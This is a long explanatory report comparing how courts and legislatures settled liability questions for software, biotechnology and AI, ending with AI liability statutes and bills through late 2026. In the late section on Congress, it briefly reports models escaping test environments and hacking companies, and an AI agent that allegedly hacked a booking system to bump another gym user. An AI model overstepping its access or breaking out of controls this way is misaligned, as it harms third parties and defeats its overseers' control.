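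The settled Therac-25 suits added nothing to case law, but they taught engineers, who have studied the machine ever since, a good deal about safe design. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so much of what the public knows about them comes from regulators' letters and sworn testimony in the lawsuits. The operator's account of the second Tyler overdose is one example. Leveson and Turner also complain that fear of liability makes companies hide the details of engineering failures, a harm of litigation that a count of precedents misses.

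### Was caution the cause?

AECL's carelessness led to lawsuits, and its previous machine, the Therac-20, shows what caution would have done. The Therac-20 had the same typing bug, but it still had hardware protection. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew its fuses whenever a new class of students arrived and made unusual typing mistakes. Nobody was hurt, so nobody had a reason to sue, but the safeguard also hid the bug for years. Frank Borger, a physicist there, identified it only after hearing about Tyler. He told the FDA, which told other users. The bug came to light without a lawsuit, but only because other people had already been hurt.

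The year 2000 problem is a larger example. Many old programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. The Commerce Department estimated that American companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, and Congress passed an act in 1999 to limit lawsuits over any failures. There were few failures and few suits. Courts therefore had little chance to decide what a careful programmer should have done about dates, but that was better than having more failures to litigate.

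For most software, though, makers were much more cautious about being sued than about causing harm. They sold programs they knew to be faulty and used licence terms to put the risk on the customer. This affects case law differently from refusing a request or withholding a feature. Withholding a feature prevents both the injury and the case, whereas with a licence term the injury still happens but the court never considers whether anyone was at fault.

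Settlement did the same for physical injuries. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard expert evidence that faulty code had made a Toyota Camry accelerate out of control, and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jurors could add punitive damages, and went on to settle hundreds of similar claims. Software inside a car or a medical machine counts as part of a product, so ordinary product liability applies. American courts have mostly left open whether software on its own is a product, while the European Union's new liability rules expressly cover it. In the best-known judicial comment on the question, from a 1991 case about a guide to wild mushrooms, the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product but remarked in passing that faulty software might be one. The families suing OpenAI now need a court to decide whether it is.

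### The four yardsticks

These questions did not all begin with a lawsuit, so the table gives the starting point for each.

| Question | What settled it | Speed | Has it lasted? | Who bore the cost | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does copyright cover programs? | Amendment of 1980 | 6 years from the creation of the expert commission | Yes | Taxpayers | How much of a program |
| May a rival copy an interface? | *Google v. Oracle*, 2021, in part | 31 years from Lotus's suit | Too early to tell | Lotus, Borland, Oracle and Google | Whether copyright covers interfaces at all |
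| Can anyone patent software? | *Alice*, 2014 | 42 years from *Benson* | Earlier answers did not | Patent owners, and companies they had sued | What counts as an abstract idea |
| Does the law protect chip layouts? | Chip Act of 1984 | 7 years from Intel's application | Yes, almost unused | Taxpayers and a few chip makers | How different a reverse-engineered chip must be |
| Who pays when a bug loses a customer money? | Licence terms, which courts enforce | About 9 years from the Third Circuit's 1991 ruling | Yes | Customers such as Mortenson | What a careful company would have done |
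| What care do makers owe people whom software injures? | No rule specific to software | Open 41 years after the first Therac-25 overdose | – | Injured patients and drivers | Nearly everything |

Congress acted faster than the courts in both statutes, but its questions were easier. A legislature can say in one sentence whether copyright covers programs. How much of a program a rival may copy depends on the program, and no legislature could have listed the answers in 1980. The copyright amendment worked well because Congress settled the first question and left the second to judges. In the Chip Act, Congress tried to settle both kinds of question for a manufacturing technique that was about to change.

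How long a law or licence term has lasted is a poor guide to its quality. The Chip Act has lasted because nobody used it enough to ask Congress to change it. Licence terms have lasted for a worse reason. The customers who lose money under them are scattered and have one complaint each, while the companies that write them go to court repeatedly and can revise the wording after every ruling.

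## Biotechnology: patents on life, field trials and injury claims

Software companies sold first and used contracts to deal with the consequences, whereas the scientists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s stopped work before anybody was harmed. Despite this caution, courts have ruled on biotechnology often, mostly on patents and government permits, but hardly ever on what care its makers owe the people they might injure.

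### The pause and the federal guidelines

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the pause to Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. In 1971 she told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene and urged Berg to stop the work, and Mertz dropped the experiment. In 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind put genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into self-copying DNA, and the other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses.

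In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced most of the pause with rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and its strictness should match the estimated risk. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, turned these principles into guidelines. The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of risk and banned six kinds, including the deliberate release of engineered organisms. An institution that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding, but companies that received none could ignore them.

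Congressional committees held hearings, but Congress passed no law on the research. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978, after new evidence made the work look less dangerous. Commercial interest continued throughout. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic gene-splicing method in November 1974, during the voluntary pause, and Yi reports that a team in San Francisco later broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

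In *Mack v. Califano*, an early test of the guidelines, the plaintiff tried to stop a government experiment because he feared that mutant bacteria would escape. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Mack v. Califano* (1978), the case did not proceed until the government had finished an environmental study, and the judge then refused to block the experiment. Although the government's caution did not prevent the suit, it probably helped the government win.

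### A bacterium at the Supreme Court

In 1972 Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, combined genetic material from several bacteria in one strain that could break down crude oil. The company applied for patents on the process, on the bacteria mixed with a floating carrier such as straw, and on the bacteria themselves. The Patent Office allowed the first two but rejected the third, reasoning that living things could not be patented.

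Purohit, in *The First Patented G.M.O*, suggests that a drug company would have known this and claimed only the process. General Electric's lawyer, Leo MaLossi, had spent nearly a decade on inventions such as jet engines and refrigerators. He found nothing in the Patent Act that excluded living things, so he claimed the organism and kept appealing. The test case therefore arose because he was new to the field and did not share the specialists' caution.

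The drug company Upjohn had a similar case over a purified natural microbe, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the two together. Upjohn then withdrew its claim, which was the weaker of the two because its microbe already existed in nature. In June 1980 the justices ruled for Chakrabarty by five votes to four. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the relevant distinction was between products of nature, whether living or not, and human inventions. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had passed special laws on plant breeding in 1930 and 1970 and had expressly left bacteria out of the later one. If the Patent Act already covered living things, he argued, Congress would not have needed those laws.

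Opponents of genetic engineering had asked the Court to consider the risk of disease and pollution. Burger called their arguments a "gruesome parade of horribles" and said the justices were not competent to judge them. He also thought refusing patents would do little to stop the research.

Other applicants in the field had to wait for the ruling. The Regents of the University of California complained in their brief, *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, that the Patent Office had frozen the university's own applications, including claims to nonliving pieces of DNA. A few years after the decision, some 500 applications on genetic engineering were pending, according to the National Academies' *Patents*. General Electric paid for the case that settled the question for all of them, though it never sold the bacterium.

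Safety rules could not have kept this dispute out of court, because a patent case can arise from a refused application alone, without any release of the organism or injury. The facts were also untypical of the industry that relied on the result, since Chakrabarty had made bacteria exchange genetic material without splicing any genes. Schauer and Zeckhauser worry about unrepresentative cases like this, but this one did little harm because the line the Court drew did not depend on the method. That line has stayed in the same place, unlike the one in software patent law.

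### Twenty plaintiffs, one of whom could sue

The line did not clearly settle whether human genes could be patented. The Patent Office treated a gene as an invention once somebody had isolated it from the body, and by the 2000s it had granted patents covering thousands of genes. Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes whose mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The Supreme Court's later opinion describes how Myriad became the only company to offer a test for these mutations. It wrote to a University of Pennsylvania laboratory that was testing patients, and the laboratory stopped. It sued others, who settled and agreed to stop.

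As a result, for more than a decade no court decided whether the patents were valid. There is no clearer example in biotechnology of caution keeping a legal question away from judges, though this caution came from fear of a patent suit, not concern about safety.

For *Prelude to “Pigs Fly”*, Young (2014) interviewed the people who finally brought the case. In 2005 Tania Simoncelli, the ACLU's science adviser, told Chris Hansen, one of its litigators, that companies could patent human genes. He did not believe her until she sent him some articles, and then he asked whom they could sue. Most of the patent lawyers they consulted said they would lose. They considered asking the Patent Office to re-examine particular patents, but that would have left the others in force. A bill in Congress to ban new gene patents died in committee.

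They chose Myriad as the defendant partly because most people know somebody who has had breast cancer. They had also considered patents connected with a rare heart disorder, but decided it would be too hard to explain. Then they recruited 20 plaintiffs: four professional bodies, six geneticists, two genetic counsellors, two women's health groups and six women who had cancer or feared it. One of the women, Lisbeth Ceriani, had saved for 18 months to pay for the test because Myriad and her insurer could not agree on a price.

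The appeals court held that only one of the 20 plaintiffs, Dr. Harry Ostrer, had standing to sue. Myriad had written to him, and he said he would start testing as soon as the patents were struck down. Myriad had also threatened Arupa Ganguly, who had helped run the Pennsylvania laboratory. But she had since moved her laboratory to other research and could not honestly promise to resume testing. She had therefore lost the right to challenge the patents by complying with Myriad's demand. The ACLU asked the Supreme Court to correct this rule, but the justices agreed to hear only the question of whether genes can be patented.

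In June 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that isolating a natural stretch of DNA does not make it an invention. It allowed patents on complementary DNA, a laboratory-made copy of a gene without the parts that do not code for proteins. Noonan (2013), a patent lawyer, called the decision anticlimactic because the Court had adopted the Justice Department's position and expressly left diagnostic methods undecided. Myriad, the patent holder, sued several competitors over its remaining claims and lost on appeal in 2014. The patents were due to expire within about three years of the Supreme Court ruling.

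Chakrabarty's case arose because his employer wanted a patent, not because anyone recruited him, and Upjohn's withdrawal happened to improve his chances. In the Myriad case, the ACLU chose the issue, the defendant and the plaintiffs, and still won less than it had asked for. Its public campaign focused on the patients, but the plaintiffs' standing to sue depended on one doctor who had stopped offering BRCA testing and still wanted to resume it.

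Anyone may oppose a European patent within nine months of its grant, so Myriad's opponents in Europe did not need a plaintiff who, like Ostrer, had received a threat. They used this procedure, and the European Patent Office revoked one of the patents in 2004, although its appeals board later restored a narrower version. A 1998 European directive had already settled the general question against them by allowing patents on isolated genes.

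### Five months from ruling to statute

Patent law also produced the quickest exchange between a court and Congress. Bolar, a maker of generic drugs, wanted to sell a copy of Roche's sleeping pill Dalmane once the patent ran out in January 1984. FDA approval could take years, so Bolar began the necessary tests in 1983 with an ingredient it had bought abroad. Roche sued that July. In April 1984 the Federal Circuit held that the tests infringed the patent. The ruling in effect extended every drug patent by the time it took to get a copy approved. The judges said any change to the law was up to Congress.

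In September 1984, Congress passed the Hatch-Waxman Act, which let generic companies run their tests before a patent expired and let the original makers recover up to five years of patent time lost while waiting for their own approval. Congress acted quickly because both industries were organised, were already negotiating, and had something to trade, advantages that injured people usually lack. Courts then worked out the details of the testing exemption, which the Supreme Court extended to medical devices in 1990 and to some early laboratory research in 2005.

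### A row of potatoes

Jeremy Rifkin, an activist whose group had filed one of the briefs on risk in the Chakrabarty case, found a better way to get judges to listen. Scientists at Berkeley had altered a bacterium so that plants carrying it would resist frost, and they planned to spray it on a row of potatoes in northern California in May 1984, in what would have been the first approved release of an engineered organism. Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends argued that the NIH had approved the trial without the study of environmental effects that a 1969 statute requires before any major federal action that could significantly affect the environment. It did not ask a judge to decide whether the bacterium was dangerous.

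In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped the experiment nine days before its planned start. He disclaimed any competence to judge the science and concentrated on the history of the guidelines. The NIH had studied their environmental effects in 1977 but had left out deliberate release because the guidelines banned it. A year later it gave its director power to waive the ban, and the director decided to judge each request individually, with no fixed standard. Sirica remarked that one could read the 1977 omission as a sign that release was "so potentially hazardous as to be beyond prudent consideration."

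The original ban thus helped the plaintiffs, since Rifkin would have found it harder to argue that allowing release was a major step if the NIH had never treated it as dangerous. On 27 February 1985 the appeals court agreed that the NIH had not properly assessed the need for a full study, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The court kept the order against the Berkeley trial but lifted a broader one against other releases.

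The White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology in June 1986. Its premise was that engineered organisms needed no new statute because existing ones covered the products. The FDA would deal with food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture with plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with pesticides and many microbes. The frost bacterium counted as a pesticide because it was meant to displace the natural bacteria that help ice form.

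The EPA had already started to work this way. In November 1985 it gave the company Advanced Genetic Sciences a permit to try a similar bacterium on strawberries. The Foundation sued again but lost. Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) reports a ruling that the permit complied with the pesticide statute. Within weeks the EPA itself suspended the permit after learning that the company had earlier injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission. The strawberry and potato trials took place in April 1987, almost three years after Sirica's order. By then another company had planted engineered tobacco in Wisconsin.

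The litigation made federal agencies study a release before allowing it, but it did not decide what a company would owe a neighbour whose crops failed. The regulatory framework has lasted for 40 years with some updates, though its reliance on old statutes leaves gaps. For example, the Department of Agriculture got its power over engineered plants from a law on plant pests, which applied because developers usually used a plant pest to insert the new genes. In 2011 the department said it could not regulate an engineered lawn grass whose maker had not used a plant pest.

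### Injuries to patients

John Moore had his spleen removed in Los Angeles in 1976 to treat leukaemia. His doctor found that Moore's cells were commercially valuable, kept calling him back to give more samples, and obtained a patent with the University of California on a line of cells grown from them. Moore sued in 1984. The Supreme Court of California ruled on the case in *John Moore v. The Regents of the University of California* (1990), at a stage where the judges had to assume that his account was true. They held that a doctor must tell a patient about a research or financial interest in the treatment, but that Moore did not own the cells once they had left his body.

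The judges refused Moore ownership partly because they feared that if patients could sue anyone who later used their cells, each sample would become a ticket in a "litigation lottery" and research would suffer. Moore and the defendants later settled. Lori Andrews, one of the lawyers who filed a brief on his side, later wrote an article against gene patents that was among those Simoncelli sent to Hansen.

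By the 1990s the NIH guidelines covered gene therapy, so they applied to the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died. Gelsinger, who was 18, had a liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and diet. He volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors gave him an altered cold virus carrying a working gene in September 1999. He died four days later. The FDA found that the researchers had enrolled him although his ammonia level was too high under the trial's own rules, and that they had not properly reported side effects in earlier patients. The NIH also found reporting failures beyond Pennsylvania. It had required prompt reports of serious problems in trials of this type, but researchers had sent in only 39 of 691 on time.

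Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled less than two months later, on confidential terms. In 2005 two of the institutions paid the federal government about $1 million in total to resolve its claims, without admitting fault. No judge decided what care the researchers had owed him. This looks like the Therac-25 suits, which arose from carelessness and ended in settlements.

Vaccine makers did face rulings. In 1968 a federal appeals court held that a maker of polio vaccine had to make sure people at mass clinics were warned of the risk. Suits multiplied in the early 1980s, mainly over a whooping cough vaccine that some parents blamed for brain damage. The litigation made manufacturers so cautious that by the end of 1984 only one was still selling that vaccine commercially in the United States, and the resulting shortage endangered children.

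Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Injured people must first apply to a special federal court, where they need to show that the vaccine caused the injury but not that anybody was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, which now total more than $5 billion. Dissatisfied claimants can still sue the manufacturer, but in 2011 the Supreme Court held that they can't argue that the vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sotomayor objected that the ruling left nobody to make sure that companies improved their designs. Like Section 230, the act reduced case law, but Congress intended this and gave injured people another way to be compensated.

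### A statute with few lawsuits behind it

By the 1990s doctors could test healthy people for inherited risks, but some patients refused because they feared that an employer or health insurer would use the result against them. A person who avoids the test cannot suffer discrimination over it, so this fear could prevent the cases that would have shown whether it was justified. A few disputes did arise, including one in 2001, when federal officials sued a railway that had secretly tested employees with wrist injuries for a genetic trait. The railway settled.

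Congress legislated before a court had settled the question. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. One of its stated aims was to ease fear of discrimination so that people would take genetic tests. The act passed the Senate 95 to 0 and the House 414 to 1, but only 13 years after the first bill was introduced. It does not cover life or disability insurance.

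### The four yardsticks

The starting point for speed varies, since several of these questions arose outside court.

| Question | What settled it | Speed | Has it lasted? | Who bore the cost | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone patent an engineered microbe? | *Chakrabarty*, 1980 | 8 years from the application | Yes | General Electric, and applicants who had to wait | How much human change is enough |
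| Can anyone patent a natural gene? | *Myriad*, 2013 | 4 years from the suit, about 30 from the first gene patents | Yes | Patients, and laboratories that stopped testing | Diagnostic methods |
| May a rival test a drug before its patent expires? | Hatch-Waxman Act, 1984 | 14 months from Roche's suit | Yes | Roche and Bolar | Which tests qualify |
| Who approves the release of engineered organisms? | Coordinated Framework, 1986 | 2 years from Sirica's order | Yes, with updates | Researchers whose trials had to wait | Products that no old statute fits |
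| Does a patient own cells that a doctor removes? | *Moore*, 1990, in California | 6 years from the suit | Yes | Moore | The rest of the country |
| What care do gene therapy researchers owe volunteers? | No ruling specific to gene therapy | Open 27 years after Gelsinger's death | – | Gelsinger and his family | Nearly everything |
| Who pays for vaccine injuries? | Vaccine Injury Act, 1986 | 18 years from the polio ruling | Yes | People who buy vaccines, through the tax | Whether a safer design was possible |
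| May employers and health insurers use genetic information? | Act of 2008 | 13 years from the first bill | Yes | Employers, insurers and taxpayers | Life and disability insurance |

Neither courts nor Congress was consistently faster. Courts did well on patents, where companies with money wanted an answer and a court could give one in a single sentence, while Congress did well where injured people needed payment more than a finding of fault. The unanswered question is again what duty of care is owed to patients in experiments.

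### Whether early caution reduced later disputes

Caution may have prevented some lawsuits. Nobody has traced an outbreak to gene splicing in a laboratory, so no victims have sued over one. But the NIH relaxed its rules because the danger looked smaller than scientists had feared, so a careless start might also have hurt few people. The patent cases would have arisen either way, and the NIH guidelines gave Rifkin his best argument. By the time Gelsinger died, much of the caution was written into the rules but not practiced.

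The industry's cautious start also did not spare it large claims once it sold its products widely. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, an engineered maize, for animal feed only, because it could not rule out that the new protein would cause allergies in people. Two years later StarLink was found in taco shells. Export buyers turned away American maize, and farmers who had never planted StarLink sued its maker, Aventis. In 2002 a federal judge let many of their claims proceed, holding that the economic loss rule did not bar claims by farmers whose own crops or grain had become contaminated. Aventis and its partners settled with them for about $110 million. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to rice growers after an experimental strain had got into the American crop.

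The farmers in both disputes lost money because regulators had not cleared the grain for people to eat. Nobody proved that it had made anyone ill. If the EPA had been less careful and approved StarLink for food as well, most of those farmers would have had nothing to sue over.

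## Statutes written for AI liability since 2024

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over her son's death, and within a year California had enacted a law on companion chatbots that she had campaigned for. By comparison, Congress took 18 years after the first important vaccine ruling to enact a statute on vaccine injuries.

### California's SB 243

The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* reports that Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings and held a press conference with Padilla, who wrote it. In August 2025, after learning of Adam Raine's death, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature. The bill passed the two chambers by 59 votes to 1 and 33 to 3, and the governor signed it on 13 October. The two families' complaints had thus influenced a statute before a jury heard evidence in either suit and before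 they produced any binding precedent.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT is used for those purposes and for many others, so a court may have to decide whether the law covers it. A company that runs a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexual material and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

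These duties closely follow the early cases. The statute does not mention violence against other people, which became the subject of the Tumbler Ridge suits a few months after it took effect. It also does not require an age check, although the lack of one was among the defects Garcia alleged. Because the extra duties apply only to users the company knows are minors, a company has some reason to avoid learning its users' ages.

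Anyone who suffers an injury because a company broke the law can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If every missed reminder counts as a violation, a company that leaves out 20 reminders for each of 10,000 teenagers could owe $200 million. Courts will have to decide whether each missed reminder counts separately, and what injury it causes.

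The statute also preserves every other legal duty, so a company that follows it can still lose a negligence suit. If a company violates it, California's general rule on safety statutes may create a presumption that the company was negligent. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports could eventually help juries estimate the probability of harm in the Hand formula.

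California also passed AB 316, which stops a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. It creates no new claim but removes a defence that might have ended some suits early. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will cite both California laws even where they don't directly apply, as evidence of which risks companies could foresee and which safeguards were reasonable.

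### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed two directives in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so lawsuits over chatbots did not prompt them. A directive is a European Union law that each member state must put into its own legislation.

The revised Product Liability Directive passed in 2024 and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question still unsettled in the coordinated California cases. An injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. Companies can't limit this liability by contract, so the licence terms that protected American software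 makers would not help them.

The directive eases proof in several steps:

1. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
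3. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind such defects typically cause.
4. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult, showing that a defect or a causal link is likely is enough for the court to presume it.

The company can rebut every presumption. The last step could matter most for AI, because a family can seldom show why a model gave a particular answer. It is also a large change in countries such as Germany, where civil claimants normally have to make the judge almost certain of their case.

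A company may still argue that a chatbot's words are not a product, since the directive's preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. Judge Conway drew a similar line in Garcia's case between the app's design and the ideas it expressed. European courts have a quicker way to settle such a question. In principle, one trial-court case could be enough, because any national judge can refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation binds courts in all 27 member states. The Court usually answers in about a year and a half.

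The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing over somebody's fault in making or using an AI system. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption that the fault had caused the system's output. It would also have covered harms that the product directive does not, such as discrimination by recruitment software. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, who was steering it through the European Parliament, objected that this left companies and victims with different rules in each country. Claims outside the product directive still depend mostly on national law, so a French court's ruling on negligence does not settle the law in Poland.

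### Bills in Congress

The US Congress has passed far less. In mid-June 2026, a tracker of selected AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report. It gives victims no new right to sue the platforms.

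The main proposal for a federal product liability claim is the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The bill cites the deaths of several teenagers as evidence that companies put speed before safety, so lawsuits and the publicity around them helped to produce this bill too.

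The bill would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. They would have four years to do so, and the bill would also cover harm that happened before it passed.

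Injury law is mostly state law, so no court can now decide for the whole country what a chatbot company owes its users. If Congress created a federal claim, the Supreme Court could. "Reasonable care" would remain vague, but judges everywhere would be interpreting the same statute.

In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced, and it does not appear to have advanced since. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

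Incidents prompted the draft SAFE AI Act more than lawsuits did. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models escape from test environments and hack other companies. Legislators can act on a hacking incident even if the victim never sues.

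The draft is mostly about safety standards and government testing, but it would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it the strongest of the three main bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models), but they criticise its timetable because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It remains a discussion draft and has not been formally introduced.

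If the SAFE AI Act's liability rule is as broad as that summary suggests, a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. If he is right, the act would make a change that judges probably wouldn't make themselves.

Other proposals address harm to people who never used the AI system. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for them to sue developers. A bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

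Axios describes an incident in Australia in which a user asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. That person might have lost $30, so a right to sue is worth little to her unless the statute also provides a minimum award or legal fees, as California's chatbot law does.

### The dispute over state law

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states add stricter rules, or it can bar states from going further. AI companies sell the same models everywhere and generally prefer a single national rule, while many safety groups fear that Congress would replace strong state laws with a weak federal one.

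In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have suspended many state AI regulations for ten years. The Senate removed the suspension by 99 votes to 1. AI Frontiers published an argument for federal override of state laws, to avoid fifty different regimes. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this approach depends on judges ruling against those laws.

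Congress then tried narrower versions. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By July their FRONTIER Act limited the override to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so it did not apply to general law or the protection of minors. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* criticized the bill for not tying the override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, companies could be left with neither state nor federal rules on those subjects.

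In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies in exchange for overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, urged senators to set minimum standards and let states go further. By December the campaigners seemed to be succeeding, because none of the three main House and Senate bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws. Democrats plan many more AI bills when they take control of Congress in January, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

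An override's effect on case law depends mostly on whether it reaches ordinary negligence and product liability claims. If it displaced only state AI statutes, even many of them, people could still sue for injuries under the general law, and judges would have even more influence because fewer statutes would guide them. An override that also barred ordinary injury claims would work like Section 230, which ended suits before courts could decide what care a service owed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not have barred those claims.

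### Principles before precedents

The American Law Institute can propose rules without waiting for a legislature or a test case. Its best-known works, the Restatements, summarise and sometimes improve the rules courts have already made. It also writes Principles, mainly for legislatures and agencies, but also for courts when a new field has little established law.

The American Law Institute launched a Principles of the Law project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, according to its *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Institute wants to use existing tort doctrines to derive principles for assigning responsibility. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, leads the project, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is among the participants. Advisers met to discuss a draft in June 2026, but the Institute has not adopted a final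 text.

The American Law Institute's record suggests that principles on AI liability could matter a great deal or hardly at all. In 1965 it published a rule of strict liability for defective products, although very few courts had gone that far. Within about fifteen years most states had adopted the rule in some form. Its 2009 principles on software contracts had little influence on courts. Judges had many chances to adopt the 1965 rule because many people were already suing over defective products, whereas software customers had mostly signed away their claims. Judges will also need disputes over AI before they can adopt principles on it, but those principles could save the judge in a first case from reasoning from scratch. That would reduce the number of cases needed to settle a duty.

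### Claims and shields

Besides measures that help people sue, legislators have proposed shields, which protect a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The table sorts the main measures by their likely effect on case supply.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | In force since January 2026 | New claim, with a minimum award |
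| AB 316, California | In force since January 2026 | Removes a defence |
| Product Liability Directive, EU | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Extends strict liability to software and eases proof |
| AI Liability Directive, EU | Withdrawn | Would have eased proof of fault |
| AI LEAD Act, US | Introduced, not passed | New federal claim |
| SAFE AI Act, US | Discussion draft | New claim for third parties |
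| RISE Act, US | Introduced in 2025, not passed | Shield for developers that disclose information |
| SB 813, California | Not passed | Shield for following outside standards |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Does not appear to have passed | Shield against suits over catastrophes |

The measures in the table that have become law all help plaintiffs, but any extra suits they prompt won't necessarily clarify what care a company owes. A suit under SB 243 may depend on whether a reminder appeared after three hours. Under strict liability, a court asks whether the product was defective or what the model did, and may never ask whether its maker was careful. Clear rules also bring the two sides' predictions of the outcome closer together, which makes them more likely to settle in Priest and Klein's model.

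Liability shields are easiest to justify when they reward disclosure. Ramakrishnan, who favours letting some AI injury claims reach a jury with little further proof of carelessness, concedes that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and revealing poorly understood risks. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act offered developers protection if they published details of their training data and testing, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The bill kept ordinary malpractice rules for the doctors, lawyers and engineers who use AI tools. This exchange is weak because a company can describe its testing accurately and still have tested too little.

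The Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that critical harms include death or serious injury to at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. A careless developer that met these conditions could therefore face ordinary negligence claims if its model seriously injured 99 people, but might owe nothing if it injured 100.

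At the other extreme, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model bill that imposes strict liability, allows class actions and bans forced arbitration. The ban would remove the main contractual barrier to suits by adult users, but it probably wouldn't be enforceable in a state law, because a 1925 federal statute protects arbitration agreements.

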